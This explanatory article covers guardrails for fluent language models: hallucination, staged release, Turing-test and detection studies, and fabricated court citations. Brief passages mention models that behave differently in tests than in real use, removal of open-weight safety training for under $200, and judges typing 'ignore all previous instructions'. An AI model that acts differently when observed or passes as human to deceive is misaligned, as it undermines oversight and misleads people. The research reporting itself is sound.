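# Guardrails for fluent AI models: telling fact from fiction, staged release and monitoring

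## Why more fluent models are said to need stronger guardrails

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The program assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A model first learns the probabilities from a huge body of human writing, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests.

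Nothing in the prediction step checks whether a sentence is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the example of predicting "sandwich" after "tuna", which is a good prediction because people often write "tuna sandwich". But a program that makes up a sentence about who ate one, and when, will nearly always write something false. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a pet's birthday doesn't, so a model may well give the wrong date in a perfectly spelled sentence.

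A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific review. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, though OpenAI concedes that the usual tests reward guessing. But readers can't detect a hallucination from the quality of the writing, because a sentence that gives someone the wrong birthday reads as well as one that gives the right date.

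Fluency here means how natural and human-like output sounds, not whether it is true. A guardrail is any measure that limits what a model does or what people can do with it, such as training, filters, access rules, labels or monitoring. Developers combine several guardrails because each one sometimes fails. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts.

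### The argument in five premises

The argument that better writing calls for stronger guardrails turns up in pieces, in psychology, labour economics and AI policy. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Readers treat fluent writing as a sign that the writer took care and knows the subject.
2. Models produce fluent writing whether or not any care or knowledge stands behind it.
3. Convincing text and speech now cost very little to make.
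4. Some harms appear only once people are using a model.
5. Developers cannot take back some kinds of release.

People conclude from this that developers should put guardrails on output, for instance by training a model to say when it is unsure, or by filtering and labelling what it produces. They also conclude that developers should release models in stages, with a decision before each step, and monitor use and output afterwards.

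Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information "processing fluency". *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) summarises decades of research finding that people often use this ease as a cue to truth. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) applies this to AI translation, where a version in simple language can drift from the original and readers may still rate it highly because it reads well.

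Before language models came into wide use, employers had good reason to reward well-tailored job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term work, and measured how closely each one matched the advertised job. Before these models spread, tailoring an application one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, on a site where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job.

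Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, better tailoring was associated with less effort, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. In the same market, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that workers used the tool for 16.8% of all cover letters after its launch in April 2023. They submitted most of the results with little or no editing. There is less evidence on how easily speech can be produced. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of large volumes of synthetic audio as well as text, but do not measure what the audio costs to produce.

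*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers calculated how often a correct answer got a higher rating than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants, who read only the prose, scored about 0.6. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

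The argument tends to leave out that readers can unlearn the habit of trusting fluent writing. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the AI writing tool arrived. The drop appeared within the first month and was larger among experienced employers, while the correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score on the site rose by 22%. Those employers read dozens of letters per job and could compare them with the results of past hires. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash usually has neither advantage.

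When employers discount letters, skilled newcomers also have less evidence of their ability to show. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where letters carry no information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues examined actual outcomes on the site in the months after the launch and found no change in overall hiring or wages.

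A separate argument is that harms appear only once a model is in use. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that developers may be unable to detect some effects of a system before deployment, and cites Galactica, a language model that Meta released with a public demonstration. Meta withdrew the demonstration within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that such effects are hard to foresee because what a model can do depends on the prompts people give it and the tools and other software they connect to it, and the developer has not seen most of those combinations. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each.

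### What each conclusion needs

The case for guardrails on output depends only on the claims about readers' trust, unearned fluency and low cost. Even if a developer had tested a model completely and could switch it off later, people would still read its fluent but false sentences in the meantime. But if readers stopped trusting fluent prose, much of this case would disappear, because fewer people would act on what they read.

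The case for staged release with monitoring hardly depends on fluency. It would apply equally to a model that wrote clumsy English but excellent malware. A developer has reason to monitor a model after release if some harms appear only in use, and to begin with reversible steps if some releases are permanent. If every release were reversible, a developer could give everyone the model at once and withdraw it when something went wrong, and haste would add only the harm done before the withdrawal. Fluency increases that harm, since more people will rely on a persuasive model before anyone notices a fault.

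Both conclusions also depend on the unstated assumption that the guardrail does more good than harm. There is a little direct evidence about this for guardrails on output. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations whose wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' ratings then tracked the truth better, so they had a better sense of when to doubt the model, but their own later answers were no more accurate.

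### Origin, truth and harm

Much of the confusion about fluent models comes from treating three questions as one: who or what made a text, whether it is true, and whether it is harmful.

Suppose a town publishes a long report on its drinking water. A chatbot writes an accurate summary, which includes the finding that lead exceeded the legal limit in two districts. A resident writes a summary from memory and says that the water is safe everywhere. A "made with AI" label would go on the accurate summary, and so would the flag from a detector, a program that estimates from a text alone whether a machine wrote it, even if the detector worked perfectly. Readers would have to check the report to find out which summary is true. Falsehoods also differ in how much harm they do. The resident's mistake could lead a family to drink the contaminated water, while a similar mistake about the museum's opening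 hours would waste somebody's afternoon. True statements can also do harm, as when a stalker gets a correct address.

Readers readily confuse the question of who wrote a text with the question of whether it is true. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites experiments in which AI labels on news headlines lowered their perceived accuracy, even when the headline was true or a human had written it. Readers still need labels if they want to know a text's origin. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) describes research in which people told machine-written profiles from human ones with 50–52% accuracy, about the same as chance. A guardrail that identifies origin may be worth having, for instance against impersonation, but it doesn't help the family with lead in their water, who need to know whether what they read is true.

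### From internal use to open weights

Whether a developer can correct these kinds of mistakes depends on how it released the model. Solaiman arranges the release options along a gradient of six levels.

| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer's own staff, or some of them | Everything, including whether to release it |
| Gradual or staged | More people, or larger versions, at each step | The timing and terms of the next step |
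| Hosted | People using the developer's website or app | The model, its filters, usage limits and each user's access |
| Cloud or API | Programmers who connect their own software to the developer's servers | The same things, with a narrower view of the final use |
| Downloadable | Anyone with the file and enough computing power | Future versions only |
| Fully open | The same people, who also get the training data and code | Future versions only, and others can rebuild the model |

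Staged release fits a little awkwardly in this list because it is a process over time, while the other entries are levels of access. OpenAI released GPT-2 to the public in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and each size was downloadable. A limited release, which gives access only to selected users or organisations, can also take place at several levels. It works best while the model stays on the developer's servers, because a user who has downloaded a model can pass on a copy.

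*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor and cap use, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. A host can also roll back the model by withdrawing a released version and restoring the earlier one. These measures don't recall text the model has already produced, but they stop it from producing more like it.

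A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer do any of this for the copies already out. The weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Users may ignore a corrected version. They can also remove the safeguards with further training. Toh and Jain cite work that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Users can remove labels and watermarks (statistical patterns that mark output as machine-made) too.

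One of the more durable protections is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This may work for some weapons knowledge, although a user can still supply the missing information. Developers cannot use it to prevent fluency, because they are training the model to be fluent.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can still delay that irreversible step. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then offered wider hosted access, and released the weights last. This approach works only if the weights don't leak in the meantime. Stability AI tried a similar order in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

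The gradient measures control but is a poor guide to how many people a model can reach. Solaiman (2025) makes this correction herself in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*. An open-weight model is useless to people who lack the hardware or skill to run it, while a closed model with a simple chat window can reach the general public, including bad actors. For harms that come from ordinary people believing fluent text, a chat window may well matter more than open weights.

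### Is fluency the right thing to worry about?

The main objection is that fluency distracts from the real source of danger, which is capability. A model that can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon is dangerous however well or badly it writes. Toh and Jain would set access by capability, autonomy, field of use, declared purpose and demonstrated safety, but they do not list fluency. They also warn against using worry about the most advanced systems to justify restricting those that pose little risk.

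Restrictions also affect honest users. Solaiman points out that filters on sensitive topics can block whole identity groups, and that cutting off a region at war stops ordinary use there as well as disinformation. Closed release leaves more power with a few large companies. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions affect people who need a model in a neglected language, or one that runs on a machine holding confidential records that cannot be sent elsewhere. Many people also benefit from fluency itself. On Freelancer.com, the AI tool improved letters most for workers whose earlier letters had been poorly tailored.

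The objection is stronger when a release is judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of what people can already get. Fluent models are widely available in late 2026, and many are free to download, so one more adds almost no risk by this measure.

The reply is that fluency changes what errors cost. As a rough sketch, the harm from false answers is

harm ≈ n × e × m × c

where *n* is the number of answers people rely on, *e* the share that are false, *m* the share of those falsehoods that readers miss, and *c* the average cost of a miss. Better models lower *e*. Fluency raises *m*, and low cost raises *n*. If the error rate halves while use triples, total harm goes up by half even with *m* unchanged. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that *m* can be large: participants chose the model's answer in 82% of multiple-choice responses, although on those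 deliberately hard questions the models were right only about half the time. Going along was not foolish, either. When participants overrode the model they were right a third of the time. People who cannot check an answer have little except the prose to go by.

This reply seems strong enough to justify guardrails on output, especially those with little downside for anyone, such as honest statements of uncertainty. It is a much weaker argument for withholding a model. Tse and colleagues caution that small additions to risk can accumulate over successive releases, even if each release looked acceptable by itself. But a developer that withholds a model's weights in 2026 needs to identify a new capability, and producing human-sounding text no longer counts as one.

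## Tests of whether people can tell a machine from a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, a person and a machine, who both claim to be the person. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report that three language models now pass. Their first results circulated in 2025, and other researchers have since tried newer models and other versions of the game.

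### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, half as the judge and half as the hidden human. The judge saw two chats side by side and had five minutes to question both partners before deciding which was human. The median round had eight messages.

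The researchers gave some models a minimal instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news. Others also got instructions to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This persona had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. The researchers also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, to check that judges could spot a weak machine.

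The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
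| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across the two five-minute groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73% of games. The 15-minute version addresses the objection that five minutes is too short. Judges and their partners exchanged nearly three times as many messages, but the judges still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or Llama.

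### Why 73% is different from indistinguishable

Judges guessing at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of games, so reversing every verdict would identify the real person in 73% of games. Something in the chats therefore distinguished GPT-4.5 from the people, but the judges misinterpreted it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes a related objection to earlier work by Jones and Bergen, arguing that 50% is the best score a machine can get by the logic of the test.

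Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger. If two people played, one might win most rounds, and nobody would conclude that the loser was a machine. They add that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like a slangy nineteen-year-old. This explains how a machine can beat people at seeming human, but "indistinguishable" is still the wrong word for GPT-4.5 and fits Llama better. The distinction hardly matters to a scammer, since the victim would take either model for a person.

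A score of 50% means something different in simpler tests, where the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of chats and real people human in 67%. GPT-4 therefore passed 50% but was still judged human less often than real people were.

Judges can be right exactly 50% of the time even when machine and human text differ. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a judge who fails because the text contains no clue to its origin and one who fails by missing the clues. They showed 3,824 people short stories about things like deception and irony, each with one answer by a person and one by a GPT model. Some had to find the human answer and others the machine's. The measure of success, sensitivity, is zero for pure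 guessing and rises as people get better at the task.

People scored 1.36 against GPT-4 when looking for the machine and 1.10 when looking for the human. Against GPT-5, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. A simple statistical classifier using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still identified the source of GPT-5's answers with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself scored about 2 as the judge. The answers therefore contained clues that people used poorly. The 92.5% figure applies to one kind of short answer from one known model, and automatic detection is harder in ordinary use.

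### What the persona shows

Without the persona, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 36% of games and Llama in 38%. Students did better than chance against both models, but the Prolific group did not do so reliably. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do it.

A newer test casts some doubt on this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game as their human players and asked it to write its own prompt. They ran the games in Finnish in May 2026. They predicted that the model would fail, because training data contains much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. After 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 judges were undecided. The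 model passed by the criterion the researchers had set in advance, that the judges' accuracy should not differ significantly from chance.

With only 36 games, though, the judges could have had a real advantage and still not differed significantly from chance. A rough 95% interval for right verdicts minus wrong ones, as a share of all games, runs from −30% to +36%. The researchers also told the model to roughly match the human's word count, which hid a clue that reveals machines elsewhere.

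Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*) put 17 people and several small open-weight models into three-minute group chats of four participants. People were 72% accurate at telling humans from machines. The models were given personalities, but their messages were more than three times as long as the humans', which averaged 5.3 words, and the humans made about twice as many spelling mistakes. Even so, half of the participants whom people picked as human were machines.

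Anyone who wants a model to pass as a person can write a better prompt, so the persona results are more relevant to deliberate deception. The results without a persona are more relevant to cases where nobody has put much effort into the disguise. A developer could train a model to admit to being a machine whatever role it plays. This might help, because judges asked their partners directly whether they were machines in 19% of the games that Jones and Bergen ran. But Llama is an open-weight model, so its users can retrain it not to admit this.

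Imitating a particular person is harder than passing as just any person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that used ten years of one researcher's messages, and asked 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues to judge it. When the system competed with friends at impersonating the researcher, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the researcher, it lost 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs statistically from chance. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a test based on another volunteer's private messages, in which imitations were far more convincing to strangers than to acquaintances. This suggests that knowing someone still offers some protection against being fooled.

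### Written text: chance or 88%?

People reading an article cannot question the writer, so they might be worse at spotting a machine than people in a chat. Studies disagree widely on how well readers do. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on fragments of news. Participants rated origin on a slider between "machine" and "human", and truth on a separate slider between "fake" and "legitimate". Their ratings of origin did not differ reliably between human and machine text. Readers did about equally badly with all six models, which ranged from GPT-4o to open-weight models with 7 billion parameters, small enough for many people to run themselves.

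In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 19 annotators judged whether texts were written by a person or a machine. They were right 87.6% of the time on average, across 16 datasets covering nine languages and nine subject areas.

Both results can be correct, because much of the gap comes from the studies' different aims. Wang and colleagues wanted to find the upper bound of human accuracy, while Loth and colleagues tested a broad group of volunteers, who averaged about two judgements each.

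The mix of texts matters as well, because about 98% of the news fragments came from machines. If the judgements followed the same split, only about 46 were of human writing, too few to reveal a modest difference between human and machine texts. A difference large enough for 87.6% accuracy would probably have shown up anyway, so the mix can't be the whole explanation.

Genre probably explains some of the rest. Wang and colleagues found that machine text fell short of human text mainly in concreteness, cultural nuance and diversity. A news fragment about a real event takes its concrete details from the event, so a machine version may include most of them. A lack of diversity is also hard to see in a single fragment, because readers notice that machine texts resemble each other only after reading several. This gives experienced annotators an advantage over someone who judges only two items.

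Longer texts should also help, because they give a machine more room to repeat itself. The chat experiments support this only weakly. In the five-minute games, judges did somewhat better against Llama when the chat lasted longer, but in the 15-minute version the number of messages made no difference. The form of the answer may matter too. A reader with a faint suspicion can leave a slider near the middle, but if made to choose between two answers, the same reader will guess right slightly more often than not.

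The 87.6% figure offers limited reassurance. Wang and colleagues partly closed the gap between the models' writing and people's in more than half of the cases by explaining the differences in the prompt. A writer who wants to hide a machine's involvement can do the same. Loth and colleagues got their near-chance result with models that were already old in 2026, so it doesn't depend on the latest technology.

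### Misleading clues and the effect of practice

People mistake machine writing for human writing partly because they trust certain clues. In the profile experiments that Stanford HAI described (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), readers treated first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although a model can produce all of these.

The Finnish judges made a similar mistake with newer technology. One asked both partners what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves, and based the verdict on a missing comma and a colloquial form like "gonna". Segersven and Henttonen scored each kind of reasoning from −1 (every verdict wrong) to 1 (every verdict right), with 0 for chance. Half of the judges started with language, such as slang and sloppy grammar. Judgements based on language scored −0.35, so they were wrong more often than right. Judgements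 based on what language models can and cannot do scored 0.29, though this was only borderline statistically significant.

This also shows how an average near 50% can hide opposite effects. Some judges relied on helpful clues and others on misleading ones, and the results roughly cancelled out.

In the tests by Jones and Bergen, judges did best when they typed nonsense, said something odd or tried tricks such as telling their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the training data contains so much writing about these subjects. The successful tactics may only look effective because better judges chose them. Someone reading a finished article also can't use them.

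Evidence on whether people get better with practice is mixed. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. In their 2026 paper, neither such knowledge nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy, and the number of games played predicted it for the Prolific group but not for the students. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answer when asked to pick the machine's, but no better when asked to pick the human's.

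Loth and colleagues report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, as readers tired and increasingly chose "fake". This would limit how many items a moderator or teacher could judge well in one sitting. But their figures are inconsistent. They state that each of the 1,054 participants judged at least five items, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, more than twice as many as they collected. Until someone explains this, the reported rise and fall in accuracy deserves little weight.

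These results do not show how much training could help, because using a chatbot gives people no feedback when they mistake a machine for a person. Jones and Bergen suggest testing practice with feedback next. The high score in the study by Wang and colleagues shows that some readers are accurate. An editor might reasonably rely on such a reader to check a few important submissions, but a social network could not check millions of posts this way.

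### Voices

Spoken conversation gives listeners more cues than typed messages do, such as tone, timing and hesitation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that take in speech and answer in speech, and human judges were 72.8% accurate. Nine AI models that judged the dialogues averaged 45.3%, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 62.8%. With text, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was a better judge than people.

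People's advantage in speech may depend on having a conversation. A scammer can play one prepared sentence in a cloned voice (an artificial copy of a particular person's voice) and hang up, avoiding much of the back-and-forth in which a machine might make a mistake. The 72.8% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for such a call. *Human or Machine?* tested dialogue, so its score is weak evidence of whether a mother would recognise a fake recording of her son.

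An older study, *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), found people much less able to tell machine-made media from human-made media. It compared text, images and audio, and participants mostly guessed. In every country and for every type of media, they rated machine-made samples as more likely to come from a person than from a machine.

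### When nobody raises the question

All these experiments asked people to look for a machine, and judges in the three-party test knew that exactly one of their partners was a machine. Someone who receives a message from a supposed landlord has no such warning, so they have to become suspicious before any skill at detection can help.

As a rough sketch, the share of machine messages that people catch is

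caught ≈ s × d

where *s* is the share of cases in which the reader wonders about the source at all, and *d* is the share of those in which the reader then recognises the machine. If one reader in ten wondered, and those readers did as well as the annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues, they would catch fewer than 9% of the messages. The one in ten is invented, but the point holds for any small *s*: better detection skills make little difference if people rarely think of using them.

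Some evidence suggests that *s* is small. In *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game that Di Maio and colleagues describe, players leaned towards "human" even when they were looking for bots. More than 1.5 million people took part in its two-minute chats, and they identified their partner correctly in 68% of chats overall but in only 60% of those with a bot. This evidence is indirect because the game told everyone to be suspicious, and habits may have changed since 2023.

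Telling everyone to be more suspicious also risks more false accusations. In the 2024 test by Jones and Bergen, judges took real people for machines in a third of chats. If the public judged every stranger this way, it would accuse many honest people, and the number would depend on how common machine-written messages are.

Loth and colleagues conclude that websites should not leave detection to their users, and recommend attaching to each piece of content a cryptographic record of where it came from. The reader doesn't need to suspect anything first, but the sender has to attach the record, and someone posing as a landlord has every reason not to.

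## Invented citations in court filings

The opposing side in a lawsuit has a reason to check the other side's filings, which is how the best-known case of invented citations, *Mata v. Avianca*, came to light in 2023.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions showing that a bankruptcy pauses that limit. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the resulting document on 1 March. Judge Castel (2023) found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that LoDuca had read it for flow and large grammatical errors but had not looked up any of the cases.

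Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's arguments. Castel searched too, without success, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Mata's lawyers filed excerpts. One came from "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly a federal appeals court decision. The court's clerk confirmed that it was not authentic. The decision begins with a claim over one passenger's death, turns into another passenger's complaint about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Its citation leads to an unrelated case, and it cites several other decisions that don't exist.

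Schwartz had looked for the full text of Varghese, failed to find it, and assumed the case might be unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Castel found bad faith because both lawyers had avoided learning the truth and had made misleading statements to the court. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had owned up in March or April.

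The two lawyers and their firm shared a $5,000 penalty. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, they also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

### More than 2,000 cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began his database of such decisions in April 2025. It had 149 cases that June and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total was 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

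The flow of new cases may be slowing. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

Some of the decline probably comes from delay in finding cases. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, recorded a total of 2,184 on 10 October, and the total rose by 150 in the next six weeks. Charlotin had only 117 cases for the whole quarter to date, so some of the new entries were apparently older decisions. The counts for the latest quarters will presumably keep rising as he finds more cases.

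### A case from 2026

The penalties can now be much heavier. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in the same New York court as Mata's. In June 2025 the defendant's lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, of which 14 did not exist. When Judge Failla asked him to explain, he sent a response that also appeared to be AI-generated and contained another false citation. While she was considering what to do, he filed another brief citing another nonexistent case.

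The lawyer admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. He said he had found his cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, who therefore lost without a ruling on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the problem. She said she objected to the repeated filing of unverified citations, not to the use of AI in legal research.

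A Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake with less severe consequences, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). After a law clerk caught made-up quotations in his first draft, the lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

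Both lawyers used AI to check AI-generated text. Unless the model looks up each case, the check relies on much the same knowledge that produced the text, and may replace an invented quotation with another that reads more smoothly.

The penalties courts impose vary considerably. Among US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, including both fines and legal fees. In two federal appeals in 2026, the judges wrote that they might have been, or probably would have been, more lenient if the lawyers had been candid immediately. The prospect of leniency gives lawyers a reason to confess early, but it does little for a client whose case has already been harmed.

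### The cases nobody caught

The database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain fakes, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many fakes went undetected.

Opposing lawyers miss some invented citations. In *Dec v. Mullin*, which a US appeals court decided in March 2026, a lawyer had copied two nonexistent cases from another brief. The opposing lawyers did not notice, and the judges criticised them for missing the fakes, as Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) recounts. The fake cases supported a legal standard that nobody disputed, and opponents have the least reason to check citations for such points.

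A rise in the count could mean that more people use AI, that more of them fail to check it, or that judges have become more alert. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains much, since it would also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But if a judge missed a fake citation in 2024, Charlotin has no decision about it to find now.

The database is also a poor guide to which tools are safest. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, and in 466 of them the tool was unidentified or only implied. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries. These counts don't show whether self-represented people make more mistakes than lawyers or file more AI-written documents, because the number of AI users in each group is unknown.

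Researchers have measured invented citations better in scientific papers, because they can check every reference in an archive. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers. The rate of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

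Even here the totals vary widely. The biomedical audit flagged 4,046 references as fabricated over three years, while Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimates 146,932 for 2025 alone. Yin included three archives of mostly non-peer-reviewed papers, and the biomedical team counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from four large databases. These differences may explain much of the gap, but it is too large to treat either total as settled.

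### Why a model invents a case

The paper behind OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination connects writing valid statements with a simpler task, recognising them. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of valid statements and random plausible errors, then uses a model to sort them. The sorter accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

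share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid statements. The term *δ* measures miscalibration: how far the model's total probability for the statements it accepts differs from their actual frequency in the training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make *δ* small. For citations *V*/*E* is tiny, because there are far more ways to combine a name, a volume and a page number than there are real cases.

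To see where the factor of 2 comes from, suppose the sorter wrongly accepts 10% of the errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/*E*, so together they make up more than 10% of what it writes. But they are only 5% of the items sorted, because errors are half of the mixture. A related argument, which relies on calibration, covers valid statements that the sorter rejects.

A model that cannot tell real citations from fake ones will write fake ones. It can learn the format of a citation, as it learns spelling, but not which page number goes with which case, because that is as arbitrary as a birthday. Academic references have the same problem. OpenAI researchers asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of their lead author's dissertation. Each gave a different, plausible title, and all the titles and years were wrong.

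How often this happens depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the paper predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many items have turned up just once, many others probably haven't turned up at all. A landmark ruling appears in thousands of documents, but Schwartz was asking whether bankruptcy extends the deadline for suing an airline, and a ruling on that might appear once or never.

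These results don't make hallucination inevitable, because a model can still decline to answer. But a model that said "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list would no longer match the statistics of ordinary text. *Innovation* (2026) also points out that the earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends, counts as fact only what the source of the training text contains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it correctly cited a ruling that Wikipedia lacks.

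### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could use later training to teach a model to admit ignorance, but they also want it to do well on the standard tests. OpenAI's researchers found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could raise a model's score but never lower it.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, *t* is 0.75 and a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the model's confidence is *p*, its expected score for answering is then *p* − 3(1 − *p*).

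| Confidence in the answer | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with the 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |

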